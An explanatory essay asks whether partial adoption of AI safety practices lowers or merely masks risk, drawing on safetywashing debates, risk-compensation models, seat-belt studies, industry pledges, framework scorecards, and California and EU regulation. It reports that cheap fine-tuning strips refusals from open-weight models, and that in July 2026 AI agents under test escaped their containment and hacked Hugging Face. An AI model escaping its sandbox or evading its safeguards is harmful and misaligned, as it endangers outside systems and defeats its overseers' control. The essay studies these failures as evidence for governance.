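# Does spreading partial safety practices to less careful AI developers reduce risk or hide it?

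## Partial adoption of safety practices, and two effects it can have

One AI developer publishes a policy on dangerous capabilities, builds a filter or trains its chatbot to refuse certain requests. Other developers, often less interested in safety, copy some of these practices and leave out the rest. People who work on AI risk disagree about what this copying achieves. It may lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, and it may make a developer look safer than it is. The subject is difficult mainly because copying can do both at once.

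Refusal training is one example. A developer trains a model on human judgements of its answers until it declines, for instance, to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can also watch for abuse, block accounts, and retrain the model when somebody finds a way round the refusals. Suppose another developer copies the refusal training but puts the model's parameters online for anyone to download. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) cites experiments in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to break a model's refusals and restore its harmful capabilities. This retraining costs little and runs on high-end consumer hardware. The original refusal training still has some value, because a casual user who asks the downloaded model about nerve agents gets a refusal. But the people it most needs to stop, those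 with a bad purpose, can remove it with modest skill.

The second developer's conduct is *partial adoption*, which means taking up some elements of a safety practice, or its outward form, without the other parts that make it work. The developer adopted a *safeguard*, a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent harm from a model. But it released an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and the safeguard had relied on nobody being able to alter them.

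Developers can adopt other practices in part too. A *guard model* is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as allowed or not. A developer can install one without ever looking at what it flags. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do if it finds them. A developer can publish one that describes the tests precisely but is vague about how it will respond to the results.

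### Actual risk, perceived risk and pressure

*Actual risk* means expected harm, which is the likelihood of each possible failure multiplied by its severity, added up across all of them. *Perceived risk* is what regulators, customers, journalists and the developer's own staff believe the actual risk to be. Nobody can measure actual risk directly, least of all for rare disasters. Chemical and oil companies use a separate term, *process safety*, for preventing rare, large industrial accidents such as explosions, as distinct from everyday injuries. A plant can go years with almost no everyday injuries while the risk of an explosion steadily grows.

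A practice *masks* risk when it lowers perceived risk more than actual risk. If a filter cuts expected harm by a tenth but everyone believes it cuts harm by half, the filter has both reduced risk and masked it.

People act on their beliefs, including by pressing for stronger measures such as laws, outside inspection or a delayed release. This pressure needs to be tracked separately from beliefs, because frightened people may ask for nothing and fairly calm people may still want inspectors. There was plenty of this pressure in September 2026, when *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar in July, modelled on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate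 themselves. Such a body might set a *minimum standard*, which is a level of protection expected of every developer and does not certify that a model is safe. It might also offer *third-party certification*, in which an outside body checks that an organisation follows a standard, though the certificate is only as good as that standard.

### Why spreading practices might lower risk

Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever model gives it. On that picture the weakest developer sets the risk for everybody, and a small improvement there is worth more than a large one at a company that is already careful. Advocates of cooperation between AI laboratories accordingly want the careful ones to publish most of their methods, in enough detail for others to copy. (They would share some things more selectively, alignment techniques among them, because work on safety can also speed up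 work on capabilities.)

When the least careful developers improve their safeguards, they also change the baseline against which other developers' models are compared. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a rival's model. While one model with weak safeguards is on the market, a second adds little risk, and some careful developers have reserved the right to relax their own safeguards in that situation because they fear falling behind.

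How far the argument goes depends on how risk adds up across developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models this mathematically for competing developers. Under some ways of combining the risks, if one developer cares much more about safety than the others, an outside funder does better to subsidise that developer than any of its competitors. Subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. Misuse by outsiders looks like a weakest-link risk, where the least safe developer determines the overall level. An accident with the world's most capable system doesn't fit that pattern, because a developer far behind has no such system.

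Laggards may even hold back by choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) modelled states racing for a risky technology and found that a laggard of limited ability does not use it unless it catches up with the leader. Human players seem less willing to hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led them to develop unsafely, though this result may not hold outside the laboratory.

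Practices also take time to learn. A developer that runs even a poor test for dangerous capabilities has had to find someone to run it, and that person can ask for a better test next year. Written practices give outsiders something to check. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review, which found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Reviewers can detect a company backing away only if it made a commitment earlier. The finding also shows how loosely voluntary promises bind the companies that make them.

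### Safetywashing, false assurance and decoupling

The opposite worry is usually called *safetywashing*, which means presenting something as safety progress when it does little or nothing for safety. Scholl proposed the term in *Safetywashing* (2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing. His example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that costs the oil company Chevron little to maintain but appears in advertisements costing many millions. His AI example was a new company that was training models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but admitted he knew only what was on the company's website. One commenter, however, remembered hearing the word often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

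Scholl accepted that washing can do some good. He thought that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels, a standard example of greenwashing, probably help the environment a little.

Lizka Vaintrob discussed the idea at more length in *Beware safety-washing*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. She wrote that a company might choose the most convenient approach to safety, or set up a safety team and show it to journalists but give it little power. She expected two harms that matter especially for partial adoption. People would relax when they should not, and a company that already gets credit for safety would have less reason to invest in real safety work. The first harm is *false assurance*, confidence in safety that the evidence does not support. It is broader than safetywashing because it can arise without anyone intending to mislead.

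A commenter replied to Vaintrob that greenwashing is easier to prove than safety-washing. Anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, the commenter argued, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the term could be used to attack people who favour a different one. Vaintrob accepted the point. This is a serious difficulty for the whole subject, though a benchmark study by Ren and colleagues later tried to make safety-washing measurable.

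Commenters on Scholl's post disagreed about one such practice. The researcher Dan Hendrycks recommended X-Risk Sheets, a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces existential risk from AI. Another commenter said the sheets reminded him of the safety forms in undergraduate psychology, which students filled in just before the deadline, after doing what they had wanted to do anyway. He feared the sheets would push researchers with nothing to say about safety into saying something. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that people exploit vagueness far more easily than a form, and that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to challenge. That seems right, provided somebody reads the sheets and has the standing to object.

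Where nobody does, the likely result is *decoupling*, the sociologists' term for keeping a formal policy that does not govern what the organisation does. Spelda and Stritecky describe a related problem, in which a company may follow its routine faithfully but the routine still cannot provide the assurance people take from it. Testers can try only a tiny sample of the prompts a model will meet, so a good test result can predict how the model will handle the rest but cannot guarantee it. They argue that claims about safe chatbots became acceptable more because of the visible practice of training and testing than because of anything those tools can ensure.

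Others suspect bad faith. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called the remedies proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that the company was reining in its own development. Outsiders would have difficulty seeing such signs, which weakens the charge but does not refute it. One of Amodei's proposals, giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, would make such charges much easier to settle.

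### How much extra risk cancels the benefit

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a protection is in place. A toy model, purely an illustration, shows when it cancels the benefit of a safety practice. Suppose that the practice addresses a share *f* of expected harm and removes a fraction *e* of that share. Suppose too that the assurance it gives leads people to use the model more, or to drop other precautions, and that this multiplies harm by 1 + *g*. Then

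new risk ÷ old risk = (1 − *fe*)(1 + *g*)

and risk falls only if *g* is below *fe*/(1 − *fe*).

If a filter covers 40% of expected harm and stops half of that harm (*f* = 0.4, *e* = 0.5), the break-even value of *g* is 0.25. Compared with having no filter, risk falls by 12% if *g* is 0.1 (a ratio of 0.88) and rises by 12% if *g* is 0.4 (a ratio of 1.12). Partial adoption tends to shrink *f* or *e*, which lowers the break-even value. With *f* = 0.1 and *e* still at 0.5, it is only about 0.05.

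People act on how much they think the filter reduces risk, and they may overestimate it. If they think it covers 80% of the harm and stops 90% of that, they will believe risk has fallen by 72%, when with *g* at 0.1 it has fallen by only 12%.

The formula takes *g* as given. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives the response from a developer's own interests. In its model, a laboratory is given an amount of safety work *S* and chooses how much capability *C* to deploy. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), where e is now the mathematical constant. The laboratory values survival at *C* + *k* and catastrophe at zero, so *k* measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. It does best by deploying *C* = *S* − *k*, or nothing if *S* is below *k*.

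When *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the laboratory picks *C* = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If the safety work doubles to *S* = 4, the laboratory picks *C* = 3, and the chance drops to 47%. The chance drops because the laboratory responds to the extra safety work by choosing a higher *C*. With very little safety work, it would not have deployed anything. False assurance makes matters much worse. A laboratory at *S* = 2 that believes *S* is 4 also picks *C* = 3, but its real chance of survival is 22%.

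These results hold only if more capability always brings more gains. Once the gains run out, nothing offsets further safety work, and survival improves. Aviation roughly followed this pattern. Early improvements made flying worthwhile and so led to more crashes, while later ones made each flight far safer. A commenter objected that AI developers were not holding back much out of caution, so safety work had little caution to reduce. The essay's author largely agreed about the present but expected this to change as systems offered larger gains at larger risk.

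Competition can produce a similar result. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a scenario in which companies learn how to make AI safer but, some years later, deploy systems just as risky as before. The web app lets users explore how a trade-off between safety and performance can cause this.

### The evidence from seat belts

The idea of risk compensation owes much of its fame to cars. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, among other devices that Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. A driver who expects to survive a crash has less reason to avoid one,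 he reasoned, and his figures suggested that some car occupants had lived at the expense of more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. In the terms of the toy model, the engineers' figure puts the break-even *g* at 0.2, and Peltzman put the total offset close to that. (His total also allowed for safety equipment that drivers would have bought without the rules.)

Later researchers mostly found a smaller response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the direct benefit of the devices was much larger. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested for compensation by looking at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A car's seat belts don't protect these people, so if belts make drivers careless, more of them should die as belt use rises.

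Cohen and Einav studied data from the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They allowed for lasting differences between states and used the timing of seat-belt laws to isolate changes in belt use. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths outside the car, while deaths inside the car fell by about 136 for each percentage point increase in belt use. A simpler comparison had seemed to support Peltzman, with more deaths outside the car where more drivers wore belts, but people may well buckle up because their roads are dangerous, which would produce the same pattern.

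On that estimate, raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, compared with the federal government's figure of 5,536. So belts reduced actual risk, but by far less than officials expected, and little or no careless driving is needed to explain the gap.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. They linked the stronger kind of seat-belt law to 5–9% fewer deaths among car occupants, and their main estimates again showed no effect on people outside the car. But when they weighted states by population, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside the car after a state moved from a weak law to a strong one. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman calls his old study "primitive" and says that his critics dispute the size of the response but not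 its existence.

Ordinary drivers may be a poor guide to AI developers because they gain little from driving recklessly. Companies racing to release models seem closer to NASCAR drivers, who can win a race by going slightly faster. *Notes on risk compensation* reports especially strong evidence of a large compensation effect in NASCAR. The essay's author knew of no attempt to measure compensation in AI.

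Seat-belt laws are another, mostly encouraging, example of partial adoption. Under a weak ("secondary") law, police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for some other offence. Cohen and Einav found that weak laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, compared with 22 for strong ("primary") laws. States that switched from a weak law to a strong one ended up with about the same belt use as states that began with a strong one, so starting with the weak version did not undermine the strong law later. But not every state switched. Anderson and colleagues count 21 states that upgraded between 1998 and 2019, and 15 that still had the weak version in January 2022.

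### Delay of stronger rules

A partial practice can do harm without making anyone more reckless, if it puts off something better. Suppose that a practice cuts yearly harm by 20%, and that a law would cut it by 60%, with no further gain from having both. If the law would otherwise arrive in two years, the practice saves a fifth of a year's harm in each of those years. Every year by which it then delays the law costs two fifths. A delay of one year uses up the whole gain, and a longer one leaves people worse off. (If the law was never coming, the practice is pure gain, and advocates of partial measures often have that case in mind.)

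There is evidence that voluntary measures weaken the demand for laws. In experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation. Writing for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) explained that a firm might want this because seeming to deal with a problem itself can persuade people that costly rules are unnecessary. In the formal model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation causes delay but also saves administrative costs.

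The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported it only when nearly all companies took part. If people react to AI as they did to pollution, which is uncertain, this complicates the weakest-link argument. A practice that only careful developers follow would leave the demand for rules mostly intact. That demand would be most likely to fade when the last holdouts join, and they are the developers most likely to have left out the parts that work.

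## Safety pledges and published frameworks since 2023

The AI industry's first large voluntary safety programme began in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Developers in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere have since published promises too, and California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to such promises.

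The White House signatories promised to search for dangerous behaviour in their models by attacking them, and to let outsiders do the same, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect the parameters ("weights") of unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI to address large social problems. The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

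The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company well behind the leaders could have signed it without having to do anything. In September the White House changed the threshold so that a company's promises applied to any model more powerful than its own current best.

### How sixteen companies scored

The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out from what the 16 signatories had published. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research,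 advances privacy and protects children.

They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company got one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. Two people separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, or four points.

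Later signatories scored lower, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. Apple had only five months to publish anything before the search ended, but the September group had fifteen. Some commitments also fit the later companies poorly, because several of them mostly do not develop models and had few model weights to protect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the pledge may have contributed little even to the high scores. The study could not test this, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without signing.

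Companies scored lowest on guarding model weights, averaging about 17%. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and no company met all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, and only Anthropic mentioned an insider-risk programme. Companies have a fair reason not to publish details of their defences, because those details would help a thief.

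That excuse doesn't work for the next-weakest commitment, third-party reporting, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero. This commitment was about paying or otherwise rewarding people who find flaws, which only attracts reports if people know about the reward. A zero therefore probably means that the company had no such scheme for its AI systems. Earlier research that the study cites found that companies' unclear policies left outside testers worried about legal action.

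Some of the high scores mean less than they seem to. The average for labelling AI-generated media was 92%, mainly because companies that make no image or audio models received full marks. The eight that do make them still averaged 84%. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information, since all had joined the same government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Every company got credit for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies also do to market their models.

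The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at the leading developers, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for everyone else. The forum may well help good practice spread, since it publishes technical reports on how to carry out such commitments. But its members are among the biggest AI developers, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of joining from the effect of being large.

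### Work that companies do not publish

One objection to the study is that it measures publicity, because a company that protects its model weights very well but says nothing about it scores zero. Wang and colleagues concede much of this objection, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, and companies may have shared information with governments that they are not free to disclose.

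This matters a lot for commitments on weight security and hardly at all for those on rewards to outsiders. Even on weight security, at least one company publicly met each indicator, so some disclosure must be possible without helping thieves.

In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the first seven signatories what they had done, which gave them a chance to describe unpublished work. Six replied. According to the study, her findings largely agreed with its own. She found that the companies had taken real steps on red-teaming and watermarking but had done less to share information and reward outside reports. The replies are only a partial check on the study, because they were short and came from the companies themselves.

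Scoring from documents can also make a company look better than it is. The scorers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, although its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it.

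Unpublished work can reduce risk, but it gives outsiders no reason to think the risk is lower. The 53% is best read as the share of the pledge that the public has some reason to believe the companies kept.

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a narrower and more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which severe risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. The company would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below the thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

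A few developers had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Other companies with frameworks include Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi.

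METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had counted thirteen organisations with frameworks two months earlier, probably because it defined a framework slightly differently. By METR's count, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories still had no framework ten months after the deadline. They included Mistral, the leading French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

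METR also compared what the twelve documents contain. The table shows how many include each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
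| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Cohere's has four. The elements that every company included tend to be easy to promise. For accountability, for example, a company only had to say it intended to set up some internal or external oversight.

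The element found least often in frameworks is testing that brings out a model's full abilities, and much of a framework's effectiveness depends on it. A dangerous model can look harmless because testers gave it poor instructions or no tools. If the thresholds depend on test results, a company that doesn't try to bring out those abilities can stay under its own thresholds without meaning to.

Frameworks that share an element may still differ a great deal in substance. Nearly all deal with biological weapons, but they set different thresholds. OpenAI asked whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so the release of newer rival models does not make its threshold harder to meet. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which is harder to show once other models can do the same. The same model might meet OpenAI's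 threshold and fall well short of Meta's. xAI and Magic, an American start-up, relied more heavily on benchmark scores than most developers did.

The frameworks also differ in the dangers they cover. Google DeepMind's covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI systems that speed up AI research, and models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. G42's covered biological weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere's concentrated on malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and on harmful outputs such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. These harms are real and probably closer to what Cohere's business customers worry about. But someone who heard only that Cohere had published a frontier safety framework might easily assume it dealt with mass-casualty weapons.

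### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) attempts to judge how good the elements are, which a count cannot show. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public material and surveyed the companies about matters on which they publish little, such as whistleblower protection. The survey partly answers the objection about unpublished work, at least for companies that reply.

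The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains. Seven AI researchers and governance specialists, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded each company in each domain against an absolute standard. Each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
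|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The panel included campaigners, so it was likely to grade severely, and a small change in a company's grade between editions may reflect the reviewers' judgement more than the company's behaviour. The ranking of the top companies is easier to trust because Wang and colleagues had put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three using a quite different method, but both methods reward companies that publish a lot.

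The Future of Life Institute rated Z.ai and Alibaba above xAI, although xAI had a published framework and they did not. The institute attributes the two Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation in China. It found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. DeepSeek had no framework either, and the institute told Mistral to publish a full one. Only five of these nine companies had a full framework in mid-2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

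Those five had been expanding their documents as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, but the strongest promises in them were getting weaker. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they neared a danger threshold, in some cases making the pledge depend on what competitors do. One reviewer called this pattern a "moving goalpost". In December 2025, METR had credited eight companies, including these four, with conditions for halting development.

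The index also notes that some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders could override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

This casts doubt on the hope that written practices improve with time. The documents did improve in some ways. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use of its own models, and Meta described its threats in more detail. But a longer framework with a weaker promise to stop can lower perceived risk while doing little to reduce actual risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had established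 a durable alternative.

### Rules that make publication compulsory

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, each of these developers must publish a framework covering, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and secures its model weights. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

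Developers are now legally bound by their own frameworks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law lets each developer decide how demanding its promises are, and a company that promises little has much less risk of a fine. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to cut firm promises from the next version. It might be one cause of the weakening that the index found, although pressure from competitors would explain it just as well.

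The law does not require audits of the companies' conduct. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill's backers dropped the audits and raised the threshold to meet opponents' concerns. The higher threshold also exempts smaller developers from publishing a framework. The law protects employees who report dangers or broken promises, and they may be the people most likely to reveal a gap between a company's framework and its conduct.

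New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, placing safety duties on companies that deploy a model in the EU after training it with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A Code of Practice describes one way to comply, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all three. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of them. Meta still has to show that it complies with the Act by other means, and it may get more requests for information and for access to its models.

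Signatories to the safety chapter must protect their models from theft by outside criminals and insiders, and plan for a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. They should also bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty working days and enough access to the model, which may include a version with few safeguards. The Code is the only one of the three sets of rules under which outsiders routinely examine the model as well as the paperwork.

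The reporting rules differ in a similar way. Signatories have five days to tell the EU about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

The penalties also differ widely. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum European penalty at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million, compared with California's $1 million for each violation.

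### Enforcement by December 2026

The first serious test of these pledges and frameworks came in July 2026. While OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents, the agents escaped from the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the break-in fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of SB 53, California's new law. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. In August the company, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal was fairly narrow, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information.

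In November the state sued OpenAI anyway. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance law but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. By the state's account, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state proves its case, this will be a clear example of decoupling at the company that scored best on keeping its White House commitments.

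That supports only cautious conclusions. The scoring of the White House commitments ended in 2024, and the institute's index closed a month before the attack. OpenAI also has unusually capable models and, like Anthropic and Meta, disclosed its escape. A less open company might have had similar trouble without noticing or reporting it. The July incidents do show that a company can score well for its published practices and still have serious failures in private. The objection about unpublished work had assumed that a company's hidden conduct would be better than its visible conduct.

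Investigators have struggled to obtain undisclosed information even with legal powers. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Private groups cannot enforce SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties (Public.Law). In the same month, four advocacy groups instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the state's unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

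The public will have little official information on how SB 53 is working until at least 2027. The law firm ZwillGen notes that California's emergency office must then start publishing yearly reports on safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mätzler thought the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

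Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office asked companies about security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and how they monitor the use of their models. These questions concern conduct, but the companies answer them in writing. The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the office had judged insufficient. By early December, the publicly known enforcement consisted of such requests, and no fine or order to change a model had been announced.

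The EU AI Office has few people for harder work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its model evaluation unit has 36 staff. A think-tank report described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The office may also lack the power to act on incidents like those of July. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Some lawyers read this as exempting internal tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the point as unsettled. If they are right, the Act does not make developers responsible for what a model does to other people's computers during testing before its release.

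## xAI's risk framework and its benchmark thresholds

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok and runs it on his social network, X. The company signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and eventually published a framework, but in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute still gave it an F overall. Outsiders can check this framework more easily than most, because xAI put numbers on the test results that a model needed before release and then published many of the results.

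(The company's name has changed twice. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, after SpaceX bought it, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*. By October it was calling itself SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026).)

### From draft to framework

xAI's first draft framework (2025) carries the date 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, so the company just met the Seoul deadline with a draft. It expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. xAI's second draft (2025), ten days later, repeated both points. The company has since disclosed that Grok 3 and Grok 4 both began training around September 2024, so the draft applied to neither.

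xAI published no update in May. In July it released Grok 4, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that it had no system card (also called a model card), the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. xAI published the card about six weeks after the launch. It is dated 20 August 2025, as is xAI's final *Risk Management Framework* (2025).

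xAI renamed and revised the document on 30 December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. In the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025) it stated that it complied with the new law and took over the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The August version had focused on attacks causing more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage. The numerical limits stayed the same. The current version appears to be xAI's framework of 30 June 2026, which no longer contains them.

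### The two limits

One limit, on weapons, required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a private biology and chemistry set that xAI had worked on with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The other covered loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It required a model's "dishonesty rate" on a public benchmark called MASK to be below 1 in 2. xAI wrote in August that it planned to add limits tied to other benchmarks, and repeated the sentence in December without having added any.

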